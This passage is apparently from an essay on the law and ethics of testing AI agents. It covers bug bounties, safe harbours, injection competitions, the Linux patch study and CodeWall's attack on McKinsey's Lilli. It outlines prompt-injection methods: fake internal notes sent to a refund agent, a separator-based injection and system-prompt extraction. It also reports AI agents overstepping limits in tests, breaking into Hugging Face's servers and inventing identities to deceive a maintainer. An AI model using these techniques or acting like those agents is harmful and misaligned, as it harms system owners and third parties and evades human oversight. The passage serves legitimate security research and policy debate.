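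A prosecutor would also need to prove damage. OpenAI's agents copied private code and passwords, which most courts wouldn't count as damage. But the agents also ran commands on production servers, which could have impaired those servers.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, along with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it. This is sensible advice, but the record helps a company only if the decision was reasonable. A record showing that managers knew of a danger and went ahead would be strong evidence against the company.

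In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. The order includes people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a later criminal or unlawful purpose, which describes deliberate theft much better than a laboratory's carelessness. Alston & Bird note that the order creates no new offence. It makes prosecutors more likely to look at a case, but they still have to prove intent.

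Hugging Face could sue for negligence without proving intent. It would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused it a loss. The ignored alert, the crashed package server and the decision to resume testing would all support the claim. The main obstacle is that American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, and Hugging Face's costs were largely staff time and repairs to its systems. OpenAI probably couldn't avoid liability by blaming the agents. Under a law passed in California, where OpenAI is based, a defendant who developed or used an AI system generally can't escape civil liability solely because the system acted autonomously.

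Public authorities are still gathering facts. US state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its records, but this doesn't imply that they have found a violation. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

The companies may have a defence under the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption could cover OpenAI's unreleased research model, but the defence is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using. It would also be strange if the Act required companies to run adversarial tests but did not let regulators ask whether they ran them safely.

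### Britain and Portugal

A dispute between the retailer and its rival is more likely to reach court in Britain. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they cause a computer to perform any function, intending to gain access to a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove damage, a minimum loss or even that the person gained access.

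The Act also avoids much of the American argument about entering an area, because it defines access to include having data "output from the computer in which it is held". A tester who persuades the rival's agent to email a stranger's address fits that definition fairly literally. The Act treats access as unauthorised if the person lacks consent from someone entitled to control it, and the rival never consented. A company that uses an agent to handle refunds has not obviously given it the power to waive the company's rights, though the tester might argue that the agent consented by answering.

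Under the Fraud Act 2006, a false statement submitted to a machine can count as a false representation even if no human reads it. Parliament wrote this rule with chip-and-PIN machines in mind, but it fits a refund agent well. Fraud also requires dishonesty, so a researcher who always meant to return the £400 would have a real defence to that charge, though not to unauthorised access.

British law is more lenient about accidents. A person can commit the Section 3 offence of impairing a computer by being reckless about the impairment, but only if they know that their act is unauthorised. AISI's staff didn't know that one of their agents was inventing people to deceive a software maintainer, so they would be hard to prosecute. Makers of testing tools may face more legal risk than in California. Section 3A makes it an offence to supply a tool while believing that someone is likely to use it for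 hacking, and anyone who publishes a free tool for the whole world to use might struggle to deny believing that.

The 1990 Act contains no defence for security research. A good motive doesn't make unauthorised access lawful, though it might persuade prosecutors to drop a case or a judge to pass a lighter sentence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they keep to certain safeguards.

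Portugal enacted a defence the same month, in Decree-Law 125/2025, for people who access a system without permission to find vulnerabilities and improve security through disclosure. They may not seek any financial benefit beyond their normal pay. They must do only what is necessary to find the flaw, avoid harming the system or its data, and report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity authority. They must also keep what they obtain confidential and delete it within ten days of the repair.

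This is much firmer than the American policy, because courts have to apply it and new ministers can't withdraw it on their own. But it might not cover the hostile email. The law rules out methods including phishing and social engineering, presumably because they exploit employees who never agreed to take part. The fake note from the finance department would plainly be social engineering if a clerk read it. If only a language model reads it, nobody has been manipulated in the ordinary sense, but the technique is the same. A Portuguese researcher who wanted to be safe would have to test the refund agent without lying to it, which excludes most of what a fraudster would try.

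## Testing someone else's agent with permission

Most of these legal risks shrink if the owner agrees to the attack. The rival shop could hire the retailer's tester or publish an open invitation. Suppose its website offers £500 for each new way of making the refund agent break its policy. Participants must use only their own orders, send at most 50 emails and return any refunds they receive. Someone who follows these rules has the rival's permission, even if nobody there has heard of them.

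The rival's invitation would only partly cover the email with the fake note from the finance department. It invites people to claim a £400 refund on their own £40 order, but not to ask for another customer's address. The rival could create a fictional customer for that purpose. No wording of the invitation could cover the request to tell the courier that a parcel is lost, because only the courier can agree to receive false reports.

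### What the bounties pay for

The rival's offer is a small bug bounty. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI launched a much larger one, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that don't count as conventional security flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), it covers cases in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent, such as ChatGPT Agent, and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's data. The attack has to work at least 50% of the time. A researcher can act as both attacker and victim by planting the text on their own web page and sending their own agent to read it.

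The 50% rule gives OpenAI's engineers a fault they can reproduce, but it excludes some attacks that matter. An injection that works 5% of the time wouldn't qualify, though an attacker could plant it on thousands of pages. Researchers also need a fair number of trials to show that an attack meets the threshold. If it works five times out of ten, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

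OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public programme and handles some of them in separate campaigns for approved applicants. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer five questions about biological safety without triggering moderation. Such a jailbreak could help anyone who got hold of it, so OpenAI has a good reason to choose who looks for one.

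The public programme also covers agents connected to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Researchers must comply with the terms of any other company involved. For example, they could connect ChatGPT to a tool they run themselves and put hostile text in the tool's replies, but OpenAI's invitation doesn't entitle them to plant the same text in a courier's tracking system.

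Google's AI bug bounty programme, launched in 2025, probably pays for the harmful action a prompt injection causes and not for the injection by itself. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. But the qualifying examples in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

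Anthropic's public bounty policy, published in May 2026, covers flaws in its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, which researchers can report by email. Anthropic's separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* seeks universal jailbreaks, which work for any request. The public policy doesn't name prompt injection, but it covers ways to bypass the step where Claude Code asks permission to run a command, so an injection that did this would probably qualify.

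All three companies are therefore more willing to pay for reports of harmful actions by an agent than of harmful text from a model. One likely reason is that harmful actions are easier to fix. Engineers can make an agent ask before it unlocks a door, but a jailbreak may have no single cause to remove. OpenAI's policy supports this explanation, since the company considers rewarding other flaws if they have a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

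Anthropic also requires participants to register test accounts with an email address from HackerOne, the company that hosts its bounty, and to put their HackerOne username in each request. This helps staff tell a participant's traffic from an intruder's. The rival could likewise ask participants to email its refund agent from a registered address.

### Bounty rules for automated tools

Many bounty hunters now use AI agents to look for flaws. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* calls these "hackbots" and permits them as long as they don't operate fully autonomously and a person confirms each finding before submitting it. The tools must also respect each programme's limits on automation and traffic, and their operators are responsible for what the tools do. Since May 2026, HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) has required participating companies to identify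 themselves and name an account owner, who must verify their identity every year.

Checking findings before submitting them protects the receiving company from false reports, but it comes too late to prevent a harmful test. OpenAI's agents, for example, had broken into Hugging Face before anyone had a finding to check. HackerOne forbids unsafe testing, but its standard penalties are lenient. A first offence leads only to educational advice, and a 12-month ban comes at the fifth. By comparison, someone who submits large numbers of poor or unverified reports gets a final warning the first time and a 12-month ban the second. HackerOne can impose heavier penalties than these.

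The strictness about poor reports is understandable, given that the software project curl announced in late 2025 that it would close its bounty because of the volume of worthless AI-generated reports, according to pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026). The audit also classed the policies of 590 HackerOne programmes: 131 banned automation, 198 discouraged it, 259 didn't mention it and only two expressly allowed it. These counts are rough because the audit sorted policies by matching keywords, and pwnkit is an automated testing tool, so its makers have an interest in the subject. But an operator can't assume that a bounty programme allows autonomous agents.

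Even an agent designed to stay in scope may have trouble finding out what the scope is. For 23 of the 292 paid programmes, the audit found no usable target in the machine-readable list because the scope was in the policy text instead. A cautious tool would skip these programmes rather than guess their scope, as a careless one might.

HackerOne's rules also affect manual attacks on a refund agent, because they forbid social engineering without explicit authorisation and give "opening support tickets" as an example. A false complaint about a kettle is close to that description, even if only a language model reads it. Even if the rival joined HackerOne and listed its website as a target, a careful researcher shouldn't send the hostile email unless the rival also said that it accepts deceptive messages to its refund agent. OpenAI's programme runs on another platform, Bugcrowd, according to SecurityWeek,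 so HackerOne's rules don't govern it.

### Protection from lawsuits and account bans

A bounty sets out what researchers may test and what they might earn, but some researchers want a firmer promise that the company won't punish them for the work. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that AI companies' terms deterred honest safety research along with misuse. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney had repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works.

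"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and waive any of its terms that forbade the research. Under the technical one, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. Researchers would have to stay in scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

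The legal and technical promises address different problems, since a company that never sues anyone can still end a study by closing the researcher's account. The technical promise is harder to keep. A company can decide after a test whether the person deserves legal protection, so a fraudster gains little by claiming to be a researcher. But it has to decide whether to suspend an account while hostile requests are still arriving, when it may not know who is sending them.

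Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers and give them traceable access, taking responsibility for any misuse. This would stop a company from favouring researchers likely to be kind to it. The approach still depends on whom the company accepts as a partner, and it could exclude unaffiliated freelancers. The alternative is an independent review of suspensions, which needs no advance approval but leaves a suspended researcher without access until someone hears the appeal.

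Company promises have given researchers limited protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief drawn from the same review of seven developers, found that none offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, though they found the new wording ambiguous. A company also can't rule out prosecution, so researchers in the United States rely on the Justice Department's policy for that protection. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

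In January 2026, HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for companies to adopt. A company that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, refrains from legal action over it, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if someone else pursues a claim over authorised work (HackerOne, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention account suspensions, so it covers only the legal half of the 2024 proposal.

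Adopting the safe harbour "does not change the program scopes", according to HackerOne's guide for its customers. The scope lists the systems that researchers may test, and the safe harbour sets out how the company will treat researchers who test them. If the rival adopts the safe harbour but lists only its website, it still hasn't invited anyone to attack its refund agent. The guide also recommends that protection apply by default to all good-faith research, so someone who carefully tested the unlisted agent without an invitation might still argue that they were protected.

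### Who decides what good faith is

Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith, though it generally presumes good faith if the researcher follows its rules. Longpre and colleagues object to such clauses because a company could withdraw protection from someone whose findings embarrass it. Under HackerOne's standard, the company and the researcher should instead try to reach a shared view and, if they can't, look to accepted practice. The company also can't retroactively remove protection from research that qualified for it.

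This is better for researchers, but the guide doesn't name anyone to settle a disagreement. HackerOne's *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026) requires researchers to cooperate with its mediation team before trying other remedies. The mediators work for HackerOne, which earns its money from the companies. Their job is only to help resolve disputes, so a stubborn disagreement could still end up in court. An outside arbitrator would make the promise more convincing.

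It is hard to tell how many companies have adopted the AI safe harbour. Adopters get a badge on their HackerOne pages, but the launch announcement didn't name any. It listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy doesn't mark the AI safe harbour as adopted. HackerOne's older safe harbour, for conventional security research, dates from 2022, and pwnkit's audit found it in 171 of the 590 programmes (29%). HackerOne now turns the older version on by default for new programmes, but customers have to opt in to the AI version.

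### Competitions with simulated targets

Strangers can attack agents in a public competition without risk to real customers, because the organisers build the targets for the purpose. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one with AISI in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes how participants attacked agents that had simulated tools, without knowing which company's model each agent used. In one example, a user got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records, much as the hostile email gets the refund agent to disclose an address. AI judges scored the attempts, and experts from the British and American institutes could hear appeals.

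Its successor, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, is the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. It allowed only indirect attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) and the later study give these totals:

| | 2025 challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
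| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The similar rates in the table don't show that agents failed to improve, because the second competition used newer models and its attackers usually had to hide what they had done as well as succeed. The first study also reports an average success rate of 12.7%, but that is per user session, which can include many attempts. By the same measure, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. The higher rate for indirect attacks is a concern for agents like the retailer's, which mostly process text written by other people.

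The first competition's organisers also measured the effect of repeated attempts by picking 4,700 successful attacks and running them against 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. After 10 to 100 attempts, most models had failed in nearly all of them. Because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked, these figures reflect a well-prepared attacker, not an average participant.

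An attacker may not need to practise on the real target, because attacks often transfer between models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model in their competition. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus. One template told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, and with only small changes it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Participants could adapt a successful attack for other models during the competition, which may have made transfer look more common than it is.

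Because attacks can transfer, it matters how organisers handle the results. A fraudster could take an attack from a competition and email it to a shop that never agreed to take part. The organisers of the second competition gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to the British and American institutes. They published only 95 attacks, which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models, so a shop that runs Qwen might still be at risk.

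These agents were simulations, so the results can't show whether a real company's payment limits or staff would have stopped an attack. Later rounds may provide part of the answer. Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI developer Reflection published in November. The report also describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on "production agent harnesses", the software that surrounds models in products people use.

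### Agents that no programme covers

The bounties from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cover those companies' own products. A refund agent that a shop has built on one of their models is the shop's product, so an attack that only gets a false refund out of it isn't a flaw in the model provider's product. The shop would have to run its own bounty programme to cover such attacks. Some companies that build AI into other products do this. Adobe, for example, offers up to $15,000 for critical flaws in its AI features. A small shop is less likely to have the money, or the staff to read the reports.

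Permission is harder to get for connections between companies, because a researcher could test the link between the refund agent and the courier's agent only if both companies allowed it. HackerOne's AI safe harbour covers only systems that the company adopting it owns or controls, and under HackerOne's terms a programme's policy is an agreement between that company and the researcher. Anthropic (2026) applied the same limit in a disclosure policy that it closed in May. It excluded systems run by its suppliers, even those under an Anthropic web address, and told researchers to follow the suppliers' own rules.

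A company that promises not to sue gives up only its own claims. The retailer could not authorise an attack on its courier for the same reason, since the courier's claims were not the retailer's to give up. GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises not to take legal action or notify the police over good-faith violations of its bounty policy. If a test of GitHub exposed a customer's secrets, the customer could still sue or go to the police. One joint policy could cover several companies' connected agents, but only if each company agreed to it.

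The owner also decides what its programme excludes, which creates a conflict of interest. Some exclusions protect other people, such as Anthropic's ban on attacking anyone else's account. Others cover things the public might want to know about. A shop's customers may care whether its agent refuses valid claims from people who write poor English, but the shop might prefer not to know, and a typical bounty wouldn't pay for that finding because no attacker is involved.

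Even findings within scope may have to stay private. HackerOne's code requires researchers to get a programme's explicit approval before they publish details of a flaw. This applies even to reports closed as "Not Applicable", so a company can decide that a finding isn't a valid flaw and still refuse to let the researcher publish it. Researchers who publish without approval get a final warning and then a permanent ban. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but it also wants them to wait for its written confirmation. A fixed deadline, such as the 90 days in the 2024 proposal, would give companies time to fix flaws without letting them block publication.

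Competitions reduce this problem because government institutes help to design or judge them and the organisers publish results for named models. The developers still pay for part of the work, and several of the second study's authors work for companies whose models it ranked. The rankings also reveal little about how a model will behave with a particular shop's instructions and tools, so somebody has to test the shop's own agent.

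An owner that publishes a policy can still end up arguing over what the policy allowed, as happened with the consulting firm McKinsey. The rival hasn't published one. A researcher who suspects the rival's refund agent of leaking addresses can ask for permission in writing, but if nobody replies, they have to drop the question or test the agent without consent.

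## Testing someone else's agent without permission

A researcher who gets no reply from the rival and tests its refund agent anyway needs a justification other than consent. The usual one appeals to the public interest:

1. Agents in everyday use put members of the public at risk.
2. Their owners test them too little, or publish too little for anyone else to tell.
3. Some flaws appear only in the live system.
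4. So outsiders may test live agents, whether or not the owners agree.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) defend versions of the three premises. They ask the US Congress to protect good-faith researchers from liability and to set up bounties for safety flaws, but they don't conclude that researchers may go ahead without permission.

### From public risk to a right to test

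Refund agents put people at risk. A customer whose address the rival's agent leaks didn't choose the model behind it and can't inspect it. This gives the public a reason to want the agent tested, but it doesn't settle who may test it. Restaurant kitchens also put the public at risk, and inspectors with legal powers usually check them. A worried diner may send back the food and report the restaurant, but may not break in to inspect the kitchen.

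The evidence for the second premise is stronger on what gets published than on what gets tested. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues looked for public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found none for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. According to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety test results, and there was no information on third-party testing for 23. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that security incidents or concerns had been published for only five of the agents.

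A developer could have tested an agent thoroughly and kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find nothing public, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% had responded by publication, and the others' silence doesn't show whether they had tested their agents. The index also leaves out specialised products such as refund agents. A kettle shop probably publishes even less than a large AI developer.

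If an owner tests its agent well but publishes nothing, requiring it to publish might not be enough. According to Stanford HAI, outsiders in early 2025 couldn't validate the results of companies' internal red-teaming because the companies didn't release evaluations that others could repeat. Government institutes and public competitions have since tested many models independently, but outsiders can learn little from those results about one shop's agent.

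The third premise is true of some flaws. For example, the refund agent may mistake the courier agent's repetition of a customer's claim for independent confirmation, a fault that appears only when the two agents are connected. Klyman and colleagues also argue that assessments before release can't be enough for a product that keeps changing afterwards. But an owner can test its own live system or hire someone to do it. The premise therefore supports live testing in general, but it supports testing by uninvited outsiders only where the owner won't arrange live testing.

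Together, the premises make a good case that somebody independent should test live agents, and that an owner who turns everyone away is behaving badly. This is a strong argument for changing the rules, especially as several companies told Klyman and colleagues that they wouldn't change their policies until the government compelled them. To claim a right to test without permission, a researcher must also show that the test prevents more harm than it causes, and that the researcher is entitled to make that judgement on behalf of the people who would bear the harm.

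Klyman and colleagues argue briefly that safety testing adds no safety risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. This is plausible for a chatbot, whose harmful answer appears only on the researcher's screen, but wrong for an agent that can email a stranger or pay out money. The people whose data left Hugging Face's servers during OpenAI's test were no better off for the chance that a criminal might have taken it later.

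A researcher who thinks about one test at a time will also underestimate the total risk. Suppose 20 outsiders each run one careful test on the rival's agent, and each test has an independent 5% chance of exposing a customer's data. The chance that at least one test exposes data is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). An owner who gives permission can limit the number of tests, but uninvited testers don't know about each other.

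### Four grades of contact

"Testing without permission" covers everything from reading a website to copying a database. It helps to separate these activities by how much contact they involve with people who haven't agreed to anything:

| Contact | Example with the rival's refund agent | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public documents | Checking whether the rival publishes any test results | Nobody |
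| Testing from one's own account, with one's own data | Buying a kettle and trying to get too large a refund on it | The rival, in computing, staff time and any wrong refund |
| Making the agent act on other people | Getting the agent to tell the courier that a parcel is lost | The courier, and perhaps a driver |
| Reaching other people's data | Asking for the address on a stranger's order | The stranger |

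The AI Agent Index relied almost entirely on reading. Staufer and colleagues used websites, documentation, published papers and demonstrations. They opened accounts where they could to look at the agents' interfaces, but they didn't probe the agents' behaviour. This kind of research doesn't need the owner's consent, and it still showed that only four of the 13 most autonomous agents came with any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. But it wouldn't reveal that the rival's agent treats fake notes from the finance department as real.

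In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues attacked 36 live services, including writing assistants and chatbots. At the time, most products built on language models could only produce text. In a trial on ten of the services, known injection techniques had worked on only two, and only partly. The researchers then developed an attack with three parts: an ordinary-looking request, a separator that led the model to treat what followed as a new question, and the hostile instruction. They used a language model to infer each service's purpose from its answers, and their software revised the attack after a failure. The attack worked on 31 of the 36.

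Liu and colleagues checked each result by hand and avoided mass repetition, so as not to misuse the services' resources. They reported the flaws to the vendors, and ten vendors confirmed them. They named only three services, whose vendors had acknowledged the problem and agreed to be named.

Their attacks still cost the vendors money, because a vendor pays for the text its model processes. Liu and colleagues calculated that someone who hijacked Parea, a free tool for improving prompts, and ran it without pause could cost its developers $259.20 a day. The researchers used each service far less, trying five hostile goals five times each. If each attempt used 1,000 tokens, the units in which vendors pay for text, the 25 attempts would have cost about five cents at the price in the paper, plus the cost of the earlier failures.

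Testers who stay within their own accounts can still take something from the owner. Liu and colleagues got Writesonic, a writing assistant, to reveal its hidden instructions, then used them to build an imitation and compared its answers with the original's. This showed how valuable the leak would be to a competitor, but the leak alone had already proved the flaw. The instructions also required the assistant to "maintain a positive bias towards the company" and to present its products as the best choice. Users might well want to know this, and the owner had little reason to publish it.

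The same kind of test is riskier on an agent because the tester controls only the request, not what the agent does. The agent might mistakenly answer a question about the tester's own kettle with another customer's address. The tester can reduce the possible harm by asking for very little. A refund of £40.01 on a £40 order would prove that the agent can refund more than the order price, though not that it would refund £400.

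### The Linux study: strangers as test subjects

The best-documented security test that made strangers take part without their consent involved people, not AI agents. Volunteers and paid developers maintain the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Anyone can send them a "patch", a proposed change to the code, which they review before accepting. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota set out to test whether reviewers would notice if a patch that fixed a small problem also introduced a worse one.

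University of Minnesota researchers submitted patches to Linux from anonymous Gmail addresses. Three contained deliberate bugs, and the maintainers accepted none of those three, according to a statement by the programme committee of the security conference that had accepted the resulting paper (IEEE S&P, 2021). In *An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021), the researchers apologised for wasting the reviewers' time and explained that they hadn't asked permission because the maintainers "would be on the lookout" for the bad patches.

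The researchers had some reason to think their study was ethically acceptable. Reviewers had rated the paper in the top 5% of submissions, and only one had briefly raised an ethical concern. When critics objected that November, the conference asked the researchers to consult their university's ethics board, which decided that the study didn't involve human subjects. The programme committee later found that the board hadn't received enough detail about the experiment. The committee also called its own request a mistake, because researchers should consult an ethics board before an experiment.

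The committee couldn't agree on whether the maintainers were research subjects in the strict sense, but it had no doubt that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected. It also believed that an experiment on a simulated software project would have produced equal or better evidence with much less potential for harm. The real patches hadn't convincingly supported the paper's main claims. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

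The three rejected patches probably took a few people some hours to deal with, and most of the damage came later. In April 2021, poor-quality patches from another project by the same research group made the maintainers suspicious of everything from the university. They had to review 435 earlier contributions again, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. A commenter on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), a page on the Linux news site LWN, counted 85 developers whom the official report thanked for this work. The researchers had considered whether a bug would reach the kernel, but apparently not what would happen once reviewers could no longer trust a contributor's good faith.

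The one decent argument in the study's defense is that some tests fail if the people being tested know about them. One LWN reader compared the study to the fake phishing messages that employers send their own staff, who don't agree to each message individually. Another reader replied that someone senior has approved such an exercise and that employees have usually accepted monitoring in their terms of work. That reply is convincing. Wu and Lu could likewise have asked a few leaders of the kernel project for permission without telling the ordinary reviewers. If the leaders had refused, the researchers would have known that the community objected.

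A tester has even less excuse for not asking when the target is an AI agent, because the consent of the rival's head of security doesn't change how the model behind the refund agent behaves. The rival's engineers might strengthen the agent before the test, but the tester could ask for permission to test at any time over the next six months, which would make temporary defenses hard to keep up. If the engineers strengthened the agent permanently, customers would benefit.

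In July 2026, an agent that AISI was testing used fake identities and a malicious change against an open-source maintainer, much as the Minnesota researchers Wu and Lu had done. Wu and Lu had chosen their method, whereas nobody at AISI had planned what the agent did. In both cases, nobody had asked the maintainers for permission.

### CodeWall and McKinsey

In February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated attack testing, broke into Lilli, an AI system that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. Lilli uses the firm's research to answer questions, and it also analyses documents. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, an AI agent carried out the attack with no login, no inside knowledge and no human involvement after the start.

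CodeWall reports that its agent "autonomously suggested" McKinsey as a target, citing the firm's public disclosure policy and recent updates to Lilli. But CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that he had prompted a model to look for well-known organisations that had public disclosure guidelines and met a few other criteria. Price therefore decided what kind of target to look for, and CodeWall decided to attack the one that came up. The company is responsible for that choice, however much of the searching the software did.

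The attack exploited a conventional flaw. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 of the addresses at which Lilli accepted requests from other programs. Twenty-two required no login, and one of those recorded users' searches in a database. McKinsey's developers had made the search text safe but had inserted the names of the data fields directly into database commands. When error messages repeated the field names it had sent, the agent recognised a chance for SQL injection and tried 15 variations until real data appeared. According to CodeWall, the agent had full read and write access to the production database within two hours. Price put the cost at $20 in model usage.

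The attack didn't use prompt injection, but the possible damage was worse because Lilli is an AI system. CodeWall says the instructions governing Lilli's behaviour were in the same database. An intruder could have rewritten them, changing the advice that tens of thousands of consultants received. CodeWall doesn't claim to have changed anything.

CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March, the day after finding it. McKinsey closed the open addresses on 2 March, and CodeWall published its article on 9 March. Price says McKinsey's staff read and amended the article and agreed to its publication date.

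### Whether the policy was permission

Price told The Stack that McKinsey's disclosure policy "(in our view) counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines." This argument has some merit because the policy came from McKinsey, which has authority over its own systems, and existed before the attack. If it covered Lilli and what the agent did there, CodeWall had permission and the case shouldn't be classed as an uninvited test.

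Critics doubt that McKinsey's disclosure policy covered CodeWall's test. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, security analyst Edward Kiledjian replies that a disclosure policy isn't blanket authorisation to explore a production database, and that nobody had confirmed that Lilli was in scope. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* also calls the policy's coverage debatable. Disclosure policies usually have limits. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2024) of the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government agency, describes the systems and types of research it covers. The *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use* of BCG, a McKinsey competitor, forbid researchers to access any third party's systems or data and withhold the safe harbour from anyone who does.

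CodeWall seems to have had some doubt about whether it had permission. Price says the company requested safe harbour when it reported the flaw. Someone with clear permission wouldn't strictly need to do that, though a cautious lawyer might advise it anyway. McKinsey said that an investigation found no evidence that client data had been accessed "by this researcher or any other unauthorized third party". The word "other" implies that CodeWall was unauthorised, though McKinsey may not have chosen it carefully.

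McKinsey's politeness afterwards doesn't amount to permission, which has to come before the attack. Any company that learns of a serious hole in its systems also has good reason to be pleasant to whoever found it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* classes the case as actual unauthorised access rather than just a potential flaw, but the entry adds little evidence because it relies solely on CodeWall's own report.

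### What the agent could reach and what it read

According to CodeWall's most quoted figures, the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. Kiledjian points out that the article doesn't make clear whether the agent retrieved those records or only counted database rows, and he found no screenshots or sample commands to support the numbers.

By CodeWall's own account, the agent read some of this data but not all of it. The database returned live data, including at least one employee's identifier. The agent then combined the injection with a second flaw to read individual employees' search histories, "revealing what people were actively working on". McKinsey's denial can also be true, because it concerns client data and confidential client information, and an employee's search history might contain neither.

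CodeWall describes all this as "verification-only" testing, limited to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw and determine its extent. Once the first real identifier appeared, the agent had proved that strangers could read the database. The 2024 safe-harbour proposal by Longpre and colleagues would have required a researcher to stop there and report. Determining the extent of the exposure helped McKinsey understand the danger, but McKinsey could have counted its own records in a few minutes without anyone reading an employee's searches.

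The large numbers were more useful to CodeWall, whose article ends by inviting companies to become customers. The Decoder describes the hack as a calling card. CodeWall then moved on to McKinsey's main competitors. According to its *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse*, CodeWall gave its agent data on how people had responded to the McKinsey article and asked who was likely to have the same problems. It published its posts on BCG and Bain on 31 March and 13 April (*Research & News*, 2026). CodeWall had a foothold at Bain in 18 minutes, and its *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* says it worked "under responsible disclosure guidelines".

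These later cases involved more outsiders. OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey* reports that CodeWall said it could view nearly 10,000 conversations with Bain's chatbot, including some with employees of Bain's clients. A Bain disclosure policy could hardly have given consent on those clients' behalf. The consultancies describe less serious breaches. According to Rankiteo's *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group*, Bain disputed CodeWall's account of the breach's extent, and BCG said that the exposed data was anonymised and public.

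The McKinsey case supports part of the public-interest argument. Lilli had been running for over two years, and Price says neither McKinsey's own tools nor hired testers had found the flaw. An outsider found it in an afternoon, and McKinsey repaired it within days. But an exact copy of Lilli would have had the same flaw, so the case shows the value of a new tester more than the need to attack a live system. The risk to the public was also less direct than with a shop's refund agent, because only McKinsey's staff used Lilli. And CodeWall's timeline shows no contact with McKinsey before the attack, so nobody knows whether the firm would have given permission.

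### The conditions that defenders accept

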